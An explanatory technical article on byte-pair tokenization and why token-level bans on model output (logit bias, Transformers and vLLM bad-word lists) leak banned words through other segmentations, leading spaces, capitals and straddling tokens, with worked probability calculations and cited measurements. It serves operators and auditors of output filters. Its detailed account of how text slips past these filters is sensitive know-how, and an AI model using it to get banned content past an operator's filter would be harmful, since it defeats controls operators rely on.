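# Does byte-level sampling close the gaps in token-level filters on language model output?

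## How one text comes to have many token sequences

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a comma or a single letter. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token on a fixed list, and a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. People who run such models often need to keep certain text out of the output, such as a slur, a password or the name of an unreleased product. The same text can usually be built from several different token sequences, so banning one sequence does not stop the model from producing the text with another.

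One proposed remedy is to sample the output byte by byte instead of token by token. Whether this helps depends on why one text can have many token sequences.

### Bytes, tokens and merges

Computers store text as bytes, each of which has one of 256 values. UTF-8, the standard used by almost every web page, encodes each character as one to four bytes. The letter "a" takes one byte. The hugging-face emoji takes four, written F0 9F A4 97 in hexadecimal, and the first three alone are not valid text.

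A model could read and write bytes directly. Radford, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, and found that their byte-level models performed worse than word-level ones. Splitting text into bytes also produces long sequences, which take more computing to process. So most models use tokens, which are chunks of one or more bytes.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual way to choose tokens and split text into them. It began in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. To learn the tokens, a program starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. It keeps a list of the merges in the order it made them.

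Their toy example learns from four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", with a dot to mark the end of a word. It yields four merges. To cut up a new word, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. Here is "lower", which was not among the four:

| Merge | "lower" afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | l, o, w, e, r, · |
| r + · → r· | l, o, w, e, r· |
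| l + o → lo | lo, w, e, r· |
| lo + w → low | low, e, r· |
| e + r· → er· | low, er· |

The result is two tokens. At no point does the tokenizer look for the shortest or most sensible division. It follows the list.

GPT-2's tokenizer runs the same procedure on bytes. This requires a base vocabulary of 256 symbols, compared with more than 130,000 for Unicode characters. The finished vocabulary has 50,257 entries, including all 256 single bytes, so GPT-2 can write any text, one byte at a time if necessary. Radford and colleagues also noticed that BPE wasted entries on variants such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so they blocked merges between different categories of character. They made an exception for spaces, which is why " world" with its leading space is a single token. The blocking happens in a separate stage before the merges, called pretokenization, which splits the text into chunks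 that no token may straddle. Meta's Llama models also pretokenize text, but with their own splitting rules.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, but its tokenizer is a convenient example, and its method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), is still in use. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo 2 among the models that use BPE.

### From tokens back to text

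To produce text, software first encodes the prompt into tokens. The model then supplies a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far, the sampler draws one, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole sequence of tokens is the product of the steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

At the end the software decodes, which means only that it strings together the bytes of each token.

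The tokenizer's merge list plays no part in the drawing. It shaped the training data and it encoded the prompt, but ordinary sampling never consults it about the output. Nothing therefore obliges the model to write a word in the tokens that the tokenizer would have chosen. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, draw the consequence for probabilities. The chance that a model writes a given text is a sum over every token sequence T that decodes to it:

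P(text) = Σ P(T), over all T with decode(T) = text

A ban that strikes out one term leaves the rest of the sum in place.

### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

A tokenizer produces exactly one token sequence for any text, called the text's canonical tokenization. Any other sequence that decodes to the same text is a non-canonical tokenization. Some papers, including *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025), call the two kinds "valid" and "invalid", but an "invalid" sequence still decodes to ordinary text.

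A simple procedure tells the two apart. Decode the sequence to text, encode that text again with the tokenizer, and compare. If the same tokens come back, the sequence was canonical:

T is canonical exactly when encode(decode(T)) = T

This is the round-trip test. Vieira, Liu and colleagues ran short GPT-2 sequences through it, with results such as these (the numbers are token IDs, the tokens' positions in the vocabulary):

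| Token sequence | What the round trip returns |
|---|---|
| "th" + "e" (400, 68) | "the" (1169) |
| "t" + "he" (83, 258) | "the" (1169) |
| "th" + "x" (400, 87) | "th" + "x", unchanged |
| "tha" + "n" + "ks" (12898, 77, 591) | "thanks" (27547) |
| "Th" + "ing" (817, 278) | "T" + "hing" (51, 722) |
| "Th" + "inging" (817, 14146) | "T" + "hing" + "ing" (51, 722, 278) |

In the first two rows, the tokenizer uses its single token for the whole word, as one would guess. It splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing", although "Th" + "ing" looks more natural and is no longer. This follows from the order of the merges, which the IDs show because GPT-2 numbers its merged tokens in that order, with lower IDs for earlier merges. Starting from T, h, i, n, g, the tokenizer builds "ing" (278) and then "hing" (722). When it reaches the rule that makes "Th" (817), the "h" is already part of "hing", so the rule doesn't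 apply. In the last row, the canonical form has more tokens than the sequence that went in. Anyone who writes token sequences by hand, for a ban list for instance, can easily write one that the tokenizer would never produce.

In pure BPE, a sequence is canonical if and only if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so as a sequence grows, software need only check whether each new token forms a canonical pair with the one before. Hayase and colleagues point out that this rule does not hold for Unigram or WordPiece, two other tokenization schemes.

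Pretokenization sometimes makes the shortcut fail, as in a GPT-2 example from Vieira, Liu and colleagues. If the text is "Hi," followed by two line breaks, the tokenizer joins the breaks into a single token. If the letter "I" comes next, it keeps them as two. So when a model has written "Hi," and two separate line-break tokens, its output fails the round-trip test, but passes one token later if that token is "I".

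The test also has to work on bytes, because a token can end in the middle of a character, as with the first three bytes of the emoji above. Common software libraries hide the resulting decoding error by dropping or replacing the incomplete character. The text that goes back into the tokenizer then differs from the model's output, which makes the comparison unreliable.

### Counting the tokenizations

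How many sequences does a text have? Let N(i) be the number of ways to tokenize its first i bytes. Whatever the division, its last token starts somewhere, say after byte j. The first j bytes can then take any of their N(j) tokenizations. Adding up over the possible starting points gives a recurrence:

N(0) = 1

N(i) = the sum of N(j) over every j < i for which the text from j to i is a token

The starting value counts the single way to tokenize nothing. Take the text "bad", and suppose that every substring of it ("b", "a", "d", "ba", "ad", "bad") is a token:

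- N(1) = N(0) = 1, which is "b".
- N(2) = N(0) + N(1) = 2, which are "ba" and "b" + "a".
- N(3) = N(0) + N(1) + N(2) = 4, which are "bad", "b" + "ad", "ba" + "d" and "b" + "a" + "d".

A text of n bytes has n − 1 gaps between adjacent bytes, and a tokenization either splits the text at each gap or doesn't. As long as no two tokens stand for the same bytes, the text has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, which is four for a three-byte text. GPT-2 has all four for "the" because "th", "he" and "the" are all tokens, as the IDs above show. Banning token 1169 removes one of the four.

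Most texts stay below the ceiling. In the toy vocabulary of Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, "low" and "er·" have three tokenizations each. No token spans both parts, so "lower" has nine, where six symbols would permit 32. But the number still multiplies with every added word. Vieira, Liu and colleagues put the number for "Hello, world" in the hundreds under GPT-2. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations of their own abstract under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2. They also count 52 for the word "Tokens", although the ceiling for six letters is 32, probably because Llama 2's tokenizer puts a space in front, which makes seven symbols and raises the ceiling to 64.

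Geh and colleagues handle such numbers by representing the recurrence as a graph. Its nodes are positions in the text, each edge is a token that leads from one position to a later one, and every path from start to end is a tokenization. Counting the paths takes time proportional to the number of edges, even when the count has hundreds of digits. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) uses the same graph to pick random tokenizations for its tests.

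Adding up the paths' probabilities is harder than counting the paths, because the probability of the next token depends on every token before it. "th" + "e" and "the" lead to the same node, but a language model can give the next token a different probability after each. We therefore have to calculate the probabilities separately for paths that meet at a node, whereas we can count those paths together. Geh and colleagues proved that computing the full sum for a text is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

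### Why the model gives them any probability

Developers normally encode the training text with the tokenizer, so the model trains only on canonical sequences. A few models train on deliberately randomized tokenizations and should give non-canonical sequences more weight. Even a sequence that never occurs in training has a nonzero probability, because the form of the model rules out zero.

The last layer assigns every token k in the vocabulary a score zₖ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

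P(token k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zₘ), with the sum over the whole vocabulary

The exponential of any finite score is greater than zero, so every token has a nonzero probability after every possible beginning. The probability of a sequence is the product of these probabilities, so it is also above zero. Training lowers the scores of tokens that do not follow, but a probability of zero would require an infinitely low score. Many samplers discard the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some sequences impossible. But they discard by rank, so a non-canonical token that ranks high enough can still be sampled.

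Hayase and colleagues measured one case in OLMo2-1B, a small open model. Its tokenizer encodes "Hello world" as "Hello" + " world" and never produces the token "ld" after " wor". But given "Hello" + " wor", the model assigns "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, compared with 0.03 for " world" directly after "Hello".

Softmax explains why such a number is not zero, but not why it is as large as it is when the model has some 100,000 tokens to choose from. The model's general knowledge of spelling probably plays a part. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models (models further trained to follow requests) prompts in tokenizations absent from their training, and the models kept most of their benchmark performance. This is evidence about how models read text, not how they write it, but it suggests that " wor" + "ld" is more than noise to a model.

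A single non-canonical sequence usually has a low probability. For "Tokens", Geh and colleagues found nearly all the probability on the canonical tokenization and a tiny share on the other 51. The total probability of all the alternatives is what matters for a filter, and it varies with the model and the kind of text.

### Three kinds of filter

A token-level ban forbids listed token IDs or sequences of them. Before each draw, the sampler masks any token that would complete a forbidden entry by setting its probability to zero. If the only entry is "the" (token ID 1169), the model can still write "the" by sampling "th" and then "e".

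A text-level check applies its rule to the decoded bytes, regardless of which tokens produced them. The token "the" and the tokens "th" + "e" decode to the same three bytes, so the check stops both or neither.

A trained classifier is a second model that has learned from labelled examples to score text, for example as harmful or harmless. It can flag a passage that contains no blocklisted word. It sometimes flags harmless text and misses harmful text, and it usually has its own tokenizer.

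Exact byte-level sampling draws one byte at a time from the next-byte probabilities that a token-based model implies, so a ban can act on bytes during generation. Does that close the gaps in a token-level ban, or would a text-level check on ordinary token sampling close the same gaps with less overhead? And what gets past both methods?

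## What a ban on token sequences leaves open

Most software for running language models has an option for banning words. Examples include OpenAI's API, through which other companies' programs use its models; Transformers, a code library from Hugging Face; and vLLM, an open-source program that serves models to many users at once. In all three, the option changes the scores of certain tokens just before the sampler picks one, and doesn't check the output text for the banned word.

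### Logit bias

Engineers call the scores that go into softmax "logits". A logit bias is a number that the operator adds to the logit of a chosen token. With a bias bₖ on token k, and zero on every token the operator leaves alone, the softmax formula becomes

P(token k) = exp(zₖ + bₖ) / Σ exp(zₘ + bₘ)

Adding b to one logit multiplies that token's odds by exp(b). OpenAI accepts any bias from −100 to 100. A bias of 5 on " microwave", OpenAI's example of a gentle push, multiplies the odds by about 148. A bias of −100 divides them by more than 10⁴³, which leaves the probability above zero, but in practice the token never appears. According to *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, part of OpenAI's Java library documentation, a bias at the bottom of the range should ban the token, and one at the top should make the sampler pick nothing else. The ban applies only to that token, so the model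 may still produce the same word from other tokens.

A ban on token IDs can fail unnoticed, as with an example in an earlier version of OpenAI's help page. To ban "time", OpenAI put a bias of −100 on token IDs 2435 and 640, for "time" and for " time" with a leading space. It gave gpt-3.5-turbo the prompt "Once upon a" and printed the completion "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary" as evidence that the ban worked. A user pointed out in the OpenAI forum thread *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation* that the two IDs come from the GPT-3 tokenizer. In the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, "time" is 1712 and " time" is 892. The printed code would therefore ban two other tokens and leave "time" free, so the completion probably came from an older model. The code would raise no error, because 2435 and 640 are valid IDs in both vocabularies. A list of banned token IDs has to be remade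 for any model that uses a different tokenizer.

The current version of the page looks up the IDs in the tokenizer of whichever model the reader names. OpenAI has also added a warning that, even at −100, the word can still appear with different capitals or as a sequence of other tokens. It also warns that biasing one token of a multi-token word can affect other words that contain the same token. This second problem is built into the method, because a logit bias applies at every step, whatever came before, and so can't implement a rule such as "not this token after that one".

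### Masking the last token of a sequence

Transformers and vLLM can also ban a sequence of tokens, and both do it by masking the last one. Take the word "Thing", which GPT-2's tokenizer encodes as "T" + "hing" (51, 722). With that entry on the list, the software goes through these steps before every draw:

1. It takes the most recent tokens of the output, one fewer than the entry has. Here that means one token.
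2. It compares them with the beginning of the entry, which here is 51.
3. If they match, it sets the logit of the entry's last token, 722, to minus infinity, which makes the token's probability exactly zero.

The software masks "hing" only after the token "T". A single-token entry has no earlier tokens to match, so the software masks that token at every step.

vLLM's code for the mask is only a few dozen lines long, and the comparison in it is between lists of ID numbers. If the model writes "Th" + "ing" (817, 278), a reader sees the word "Thing". But neither 51 nor 722 has occurred, so the mask never applies.

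Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the documentation for version 5.9.0 of Transformers, makes the strongest promise. It describes a class called NoBadWordsLogitsProcessor as enforcing that "specified sequences will never be selected". This is true of sequences of token IDs, which the class takes as input. The user has to turn words into IDs first, and whether the class blocks a word depends a good deal on how they do it.

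Hugging Face advises encoding each banned word with a leading space. In its example, GPT-2 completes "In a word, the cake is a" with "bit of a mess". With " mess" banned, the completion becomes "bit of a surprise". This entry covers only the form with the space, so "mess" needs a separate entry for when it directly follows an opening quotation mark or a line break. The setting that adds the space works only with some of the library's slower tokenizers.

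The documentation for a related class, which biases sequences without banning them outright, shows what happens when the space is missing. In the example, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, completes a man's full name. A bias of −10 on his surname, encoded without a leading space, doesn't change the output. When the space is added, the model gives him a different surname. Hugging Face marks the tip about spaces as important, but doesn't mention other segmentations in either place.

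vLLM takes banned words as text and does the encoding itself. Its developers promise less. They describe the list as words that the model may not generate, and then add that "only the last token of a corresponding token sequence is not allowed", and only when that token would complete the sequence. They don't spell out that a word has many corresponding sequences, of which the software lists at most two.

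The code that picks those two also leaves a gap. For each word, vLLM lists the encoding without a leading space. It then encodes the word with a leading space, but lists that encoding only if it starts with a different token and has the same number of tokens as the first. This rule makes sense for tokenizers that treat the space as a separate token, because the first entry then catches the word with or without a space. It works badly for tokenizers that merge the space into the word. Suppose such a tokenizer has a single token for " kettle" but splits "kettle" into "k" + "ettle". The two encodings differ in length, so vLLM lists only "k" + "ettle", and the model can still write " kettle" in the middle of any sentence, where the word usually occurs.

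Typing a space in front of the word doesn't help, because the code strips leading spaces before encoding. The operator would have to ban the token " kettle" by its ID, through vLLM's logit-bias option. That option can't be used with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a faster method draft several tokens ahead. vLLM also doesn't add entries for capitalized forms, so "Kettle" needs a separate line in the list.

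The two programs also differ in where they look for the start of a sequence. vLLM compares an entry only with tokens the model has generated, so if the list contains "red kettle" and the prompt ends in "red", the model can complete the phrase. Transformers normally includes the prompt in the comparison. Whether this matters depends on whether the operator wants to keep the phrase out of the whole document or only the model's reply.

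Masking the last token also means that the ban takes effect only after the model has written the rest of the sequence, and the model has to continue from there. After "T" it can't write "hing", but the "T" is already in the output. For sequences of more than one token, Hugging Face therefore suggests beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and can drop one that has reached a dead end. It also suggests biasing the earlier tokens of the sequence, which makes the ban act sooner but affects every other word that begins with the same tokens.

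### How banned text gets past the list

An entry matches one series of tokens. The same word can reach the reader in several other ways:

| Kind of miss | On the list | In the output |
|---|---|---|
| Another segmentation | "T" + "hing" | "Th" + "ing" |
| Leading space | "time" | " time" |
| Capital letter | "time" | "Time" |
| Longer token that contains the string | "thank" | "thanks" |
| Token that straddles the string's edge | "Th" | "T" + "hing" |

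Only the first of these involves a non-canonical tokenization. The others occur in text exactly as the tokenizer would encode it, so a model that wrote only canonical sequences would still get past the list.

A filter on text handles leading spaces and capitals differently, although OpenAI mentions them together in its advice on looking up token IDs. The string " time" contains the four bytes of "time", so a search of the decoded text finds it. "Time" begins with a different byte, so an exact search misses it, just as the token list does. The operator has to add the capitalized form or make the search ignore capitals.

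A longer token that contains the banned string may or may not be something the operator wants to stop. In GPT-2, for example, "thanks" is a single token with its own ID (27547), separate from "thank". If the banned string is the name of an unreleased product, the plural also reveals the name. But if it is an ordinary short word like "art", it appears in harmless words like "party". A text-level rule can specify which of these longer words to block, whereas the effect of a token list depends on which letter combinations were frequent enough in the tokenizer's training text to become tokens.

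The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook. A token sequence can match a banned string only if the string starts and ends at token boundaries. In the canonical tokenization of "Thing", the "T" is one token and the "h" belongs to the next, so a ban on the token "Th" has no effect. Leading spaces cause the same problem more often, because the first token of a word in running text usually includes the space before it. If an operator lists "b" + "ad" as a second way to write "bad" and the model writes " b" + "ad", the entry doesn't match because the first token begins one byte before the string.

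Neighbouring text can also change the canonical tokens of a string, as with GPT-2's line breaks. An operator who wants single-paragraph replies might encode two line breaks, get the single token that joins them, and ban it. The model can still start a new paragraph with two separate line-break tokens, and these are the canonical tokens if the paragraph begins with "I".

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, handle the first row of the table by converting each candidate output to its canonical tokenization before testing it against the ban. This is meant to cover "all the possible ways of generating a given expression", a problem they note users of the Transformers library had already discussed on its issue tracker. The method turns "Th" + "ing" back into "T" + "hing", which matches the entry. The tokens in the other rows are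 already canonical, so the method doesn't change them, and each variant still needs its own entry.

An operator could instead list every segmentation, but a ten-letter word can have up to 512 and a twenty-letter phrase up to 524,288. Each variant with a space or a capital adds more, and vLLM's mask goes through the whole list before every draw. Even a complete list would miss the straddling tokens unless the operator also listed every token that ends with the first letters of the string or begins with its last ones.

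### When the ban hits innocent words

A filter can use a shorter list by banning only the first piece of a word. This blocks every segmentation of the word that starts with that piece, but it also blocks other words when their segmentation starts with the same piece.

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer might encode as "cat" + "atonic". Banning the first token also bans every other word whose encoding starts with "cat". Masking "atonic" after "cat" would avoid this, but a logit bias can't do that.

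Paech and colleagues also measured how much token banning harms a model's writing. They tested several ways to rid fiction of overused words and phrases, including a logit bias of −100 on lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns. The model was Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, and GPT-5 graded 1,000 outputs per condition for writing quality. With 8,000 banned patterns, Gemma's score fell from 67.8 out of 100 to 28, and its text was full of repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. They call token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

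Most of the damage came from banning fragments, and very little from losing the 8,000 phrases themselves. The same study included a sampler that acts only after a complete banned phrase has appeared in the text. It stopped every pattern on the same lists, and the quality score rose slightly above the baseline. Few operators need a list of 8,000 patterns, and a ban on a dozen words would do far less harm. The harm also depends on which tokens are on the list, since banning a common fragment does more harm than banning a rare one.

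In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo, a party game in which players describe a word without using certain other words, on 194 Italian cards. One of their filters took the stem of each forbidden word and masked every token that began with the stem, as well as every token that was a beginning of the stem. Masking the beginnings stops the model from building the stem out of shorter tokens. For example, if "per" is a stem, the model can't start the word with the token "p" or "pe".

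One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an exclamation meaning roughly "what a misery". "Per" means "for" and "la" means "the", and the filter treated each as a separate forbidden word. It masked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles, the Italian "larghezza" ("width") and the English " permitting". The average card masked 469 of the 262,145 tokens in the vocabulary. It is hard to write Italian without "per" and "la", even though 2,171 tokens are less than 1% of the vocabulary.

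### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a token-level ban can leak. Suppose that a model is about to start a word, and that its probabilities for the first token include these:

| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.020 |
| "bat" | 0.002 |
| "ba" | 0.004 |
| "b" | 0.010 |

All other tokens share the remaining 0.964. The operator wants to ban "bad", while "bat" is an innocent neighbour that should stay available. If the model starts with "ba", the next token is "d" with probability 0.1. If it starts with "b", the next token is "ad" with probability 0.02 or "a" with probability 0.1, and after "b" + "a" the probability of "d" is 0.2. That makes four ways to write "bad":

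| Token sequence | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
| "ba" + "d" | 0.004 × 0.1 | 0.0004 |
| "b" + "ad" | 0.010 × 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| "b" + "a" + "d" | 0.010 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| Total | | 0.0208 |

The single token accounts for 96% of the total. The operator now bans it and nothing else. The other three sequences keep their 0.0008 between them, but the remaining first tokens have to add up to one again, so the sampler divides each of their probabilities by 1 − 0.020:

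leak = 0.0008 / 0.98 ≈ 0.00082

The probability of the text "bad" has fallen from about 2% to about 0.08%. (The token "bat" has gone up slightly, from 0.002 to 0.00204.) For a filter meant to make a word rarer, this is a good result. For one meant to keep a password out of the output it is poor, because the model gets many chances. The probability of at least one leak in 1,000 independent occasions is

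1 − (1 − 0.00082)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

An occasion is a point at which the model might start the word with these probabilities. In real text the probabilities change with the context, and occasions within one reply are not independent. Samplers that discard unlikely tokens might also remove "ba" and "b" before the draw. The 56% therefore only illustrates how a small leak adds up.

The division matters more when the prompt makes the banned word very likely. Suppose the token "bad" had a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.020, and the other three sequences that spell the word still had 0.0008 in total. The mask would remove 0.9 and divide every remaining probability by 0.1, so the leak would be 0.008, ten times the probability those three sequences had before the ban.

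With the original numbers, the operator could close the leak by also banning the tokens "ba" and "b". Together these have a probability of 0.014, of which 0.0008 leads to "bad" and 0.0132 to other text, so the extra bans would block more than 16 times as much other text as "bad". The model could still use the token "bat", but any word it would have started with "ba" or "b" would have to start with a different token or be left out. Adding the sequences "ba" + "d", "b" + "ad" and "b" + "a" + "d" to the list is more precise and reduces the leak at this point to zero, but it doesn't stop " bad", "Bad" or a longer token that contains the letters.

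Anyone who audits such a filter should search the decoded output. Searching the token logs for the banned ID finds nothing, because the mask blocks that token and the leaks consist of other tokens. The audit also needs a large sample. At a leak rate of 0.08%, a test of 100 occasions has a 92% chance of finding no leaks. The auditor needs about 3,700 occasions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

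## How often models write text in non-canonical tokens

A ban on a word's canonical tokens fails when the model spells the word with other tokens. Two published estimates of how often models do this appear to conflict, mostly because they measure different things in different units. One puts the probability of non-canonical sequences so low that it hardly matters, while the other implies that most of what some models write contains at least one non-canonical pair of tokens. Both teams took their measurements without a ban in place, and a ban changes the rate.

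### The share of a given text

Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, started from existing text and asked how much probability people miss when they score only its canonical tokenization. Nobody can add up every tokenization of a long text, so they estimated the sum with a sampler, which works in three steps:

1. The model goes through the text token by token, but may choose only tokens that continue the given text.
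2. At each step, the sampler records the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.
3. The product of these totals is one estimate of the text's probability, and the average over many runs approaches the true sum.

Across a range of models and datasets, the estimated sum and the canonical score differed in most cases by at most 0.5% of the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the text's probability). The gap was wider for text with long, complex words. Geh and colleagues used the same sampler with Gemma-2B, Llama2-7B and Mamba-130M on text from a set of science questions, and the estimated sum was never meaningfully higher than the canonical probability in their tests.

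They also found exceptions, which matter more for a ban than the average does. Gemma's tokenizer splits " tongueless" into three tokens, but the model gives that version 47% of the word's probability and gives " tongue" + "less" 52%. For the unusual word "Hypnopaturist", the canonical "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu" + "rist" gets 0.04% and "Hyp" + "no" + "patu" + "rist" gets 99.48%, so an operator who banned only the tokenizer's output would leave almost all of the word's probability unblocked. Passwords, usernames and the names of unreleased products are often rare strings like this, so an average over ordinary text is a poor estimate of how often models write them in non-canonical tokens.

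Odd formatting can have the same effect. Vieira and colleagues found an example in a dataset of Wikipedia articles, a passage about an English actor. GPT-2 gives the canonical tokenization only 2.7% of the passage's total probability. The more likely tokenizations differ from it mainly in how they split the line breaks and the symbol "@-@", which the dataset uses for a hyphen.

### The share of samples

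The rates look much higher when the model writes freely and a sample counts as non-canonical if it contains even one non-canonical token. When Geh and colleagues let their three models write without a prompt, longer samples were less likely to be canonical. Most of the non-canonical samples were not in English, and many were code.

Vieira and colleagues ran a similar test on six models. They give the loss (how badly a model predicts real text, here in bits per text) before and after restricting each model to canonical sequences. The difference between the two equals −log₂ of the proportion of canonical samples, so a difference of 2 bits means that a quarter of the samples are canonical:

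| Model | Difference in loss (bits) | Canonical samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.9 | 27% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.9–2.0 | 25–27% |
| GPT-2 large | 1.2 | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.5 | 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.8–0.9 | 54–57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 38% |

These are whole samples, up to 1,024 tokens long for GPT-2. Larger models don't reliably produce more canonical samples, since the 8B Llama produces fewer than the 3B.

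The non-canonical pairs include " normal" + "ized" and " wrong" + "ful" in GPT-2 small, and runs of tabs and unusual spaces in the Llama models. Vieira and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which words a model splits non-canonically. About 62 in 100 samples from Llama 3.1 8B contain a non-canonical pair, but the twenty most common pairs together occur fewer than two times per 100 samples. The rest are spread across a very large number of rare pairs, so an operator can't close the gap by adding a few common variants to the ban list.

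Unprompted samples are not how most people use a model. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, gave models ordinary tasks, most of them based on short Wikipedia texts. The table shows what percentage of the German outputs were non-canonical:

| Task | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 6% | 18% |
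| Spell checking | 10% | 19% |
| Rephrasing | 6% | 5% |
| Maths problems | 22% | 29% |

Several commercial services don't reveal the tokens in an output, but they report how many there were because they charge by the token. If two identical texts have different token counts, at least one must be non-canonical. Chatzi and colleagues found such pairs in German from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They found none from Google's, though a few of its outputs (under 1%) were non-canonical. In Turkish and Swahili, one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models produced such a pair for at least 7% of prompts.

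### From loss to probability

Hayase and colleagues measured the probability of a stray token one step at a time. They took English text from the training corpus of OLMo2 and, at each position, masked every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. The real next token is always canonical, so the mask makes it more likely and lowers the loss. The loss fell by 2.91 × 10⁻⁴ nats per byte for the 1B model and by 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B model. (A nat is like a bit, but uses natural logarithms.)

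These numbers can be turned into the chance of a stray token:

1. Suppose that non-canonical tokens hold a share m of the next-token probability. The mask divides every other probability by 1 − m, so the loss falls by −ln(1 − m), which is almost exactly m when m is small.
2. The corpus has 4.518 characters per token, and an English character is nearly always one byte. For the 1B model, the fall per token is 0.000291 × 4.518 ≈ 0.0013, so m is about 0.13%. For the 7B model it is about 0.09%.
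3. The chance that 500 tokens in a row are all canonical is about exp(−500 × 0.0013) ≈ 0.52. The chance of at least one stray token is therefore about 48% for the 1B model, and 37% for the 7B model by the same steps.

Both percentages are upper limits, because they are calculated as if stray tokens were equally likely in every text. If all the probability of stray tokens fell in a tenth of the texts, nearly all of those texts would contain one and the rest would contain none, so a text's overall chance of containing one would be about 10%. Some clustering is likely, since rare words are not spread evenly over texts.

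The calculation also assumes that the model's output resembles the corpus and that the sampler doesn't discard unlikely tokens. The 1B model's loss before masking is 1.056 nats per byte, but in another test on the same corpus it is 2.67 nats per token, or about 0.59 per byte. The model probably had less context in the masking test, so 48% is a rough figure.

Hayase and colleagues describe the earlier papers as reaching opposite conclusions, with Chirkova and colleagues finding the non-canonical share negligible and the later work finding that it isn't. Their own results are consistent with both. For the 1B model, masking lowers the loss by less than 0.03%, well below the 0.5% that Chirkova and colleagues reported, but a reduction of that size is still consistent with almost half of all 500-token texts containing a non-canonical token.

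Log-likelihood grows in magnitude with the length of a text, so a small percentage gap can mean a large difference in probability. At 2.67 nats per token, a 500-token text has a log-likelihood of about −1,335. A 0.5% gap is then 6.7 nats, which would leave the canonical tokenization with about 1/800 of the text's total probability. A 0.5% gap matters little when comparing two models' scores, but it doesn't show that long outputs are canonical.

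The figures from Vieira and colleagues also fit. The 1.5 bits for Llama 3.2 1B equal about 1.04 nats per sample. The canonical share for the Llama models stops falling after about 256 tokens, and 1.04 nats over 256 tokens is about 0.4% per token. That rate is three times the one for OLMo2 1B, a plausible difference for unprompted samples that may include code and other languages.

### Training on randomly split text

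Developers can greatly raise these rates without intending to. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on text they had split into tokens partly at random, including the answers the model was learning to write. Others have proposed such training to improve how well a model handles spelling.

With no random splitting of the training text, 0.01% of the tokens in the model's output were non-canonical. The rate rose to 1.7% when splitting lengthened the training text by 9%, and reached 92% with heavier splitting before falling to 42% at the heaviest setting. In this test the model always wrote its most likely next token, so the 0.01% is not comparable with the rates above for random sampling.

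Wolf and colleagues also proved that this happens because the training loss is lowest when the model reproduces the random mix of tokenizations it was trained on. If developers randomize the tokenization of the prompts only, as in consistency training, the loss does not encourage the model to write non-canonical tokens in this way. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model should therefore find out how its makers tokenized the answers in the training data. At rates like 84% or 92%, a list of canonical sequences would probably miss most occurrences of a banned word.

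### The rate with the ban switched on

All these rates describe models that were free to use the canonical tokens. With a ban on, the leak also depends on how likely the word was, as in the worked example with "bad". Let p be the probability that the model writes the banned word next, in any tokens, and let r be the share of p that belongs to the non-canonical versions. If the canonical version is a single token, the general formula is

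leak = rp / (1 − (1 − r)p)

Here is the leak when r is 0.1%:

| Probability of the word before the ban (p) | Leak with the ban on |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

The ban raises the chance that the model in the last row writes the word in non-canonical tokens from about 0.1% to 50%, because it leaves the model with almost no other likely output.

Banning a sequence of several tokens can create this situation even under an ordinary prompt, because the software masks only the last token. Once a model has written "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu", it is almost certain to finish the word. If "rist" is masked, the model must either write those four letters with other tokens, such as "r" + "ist", or end the word differently. The value of r at that point may be very different from its value at the start of the word.

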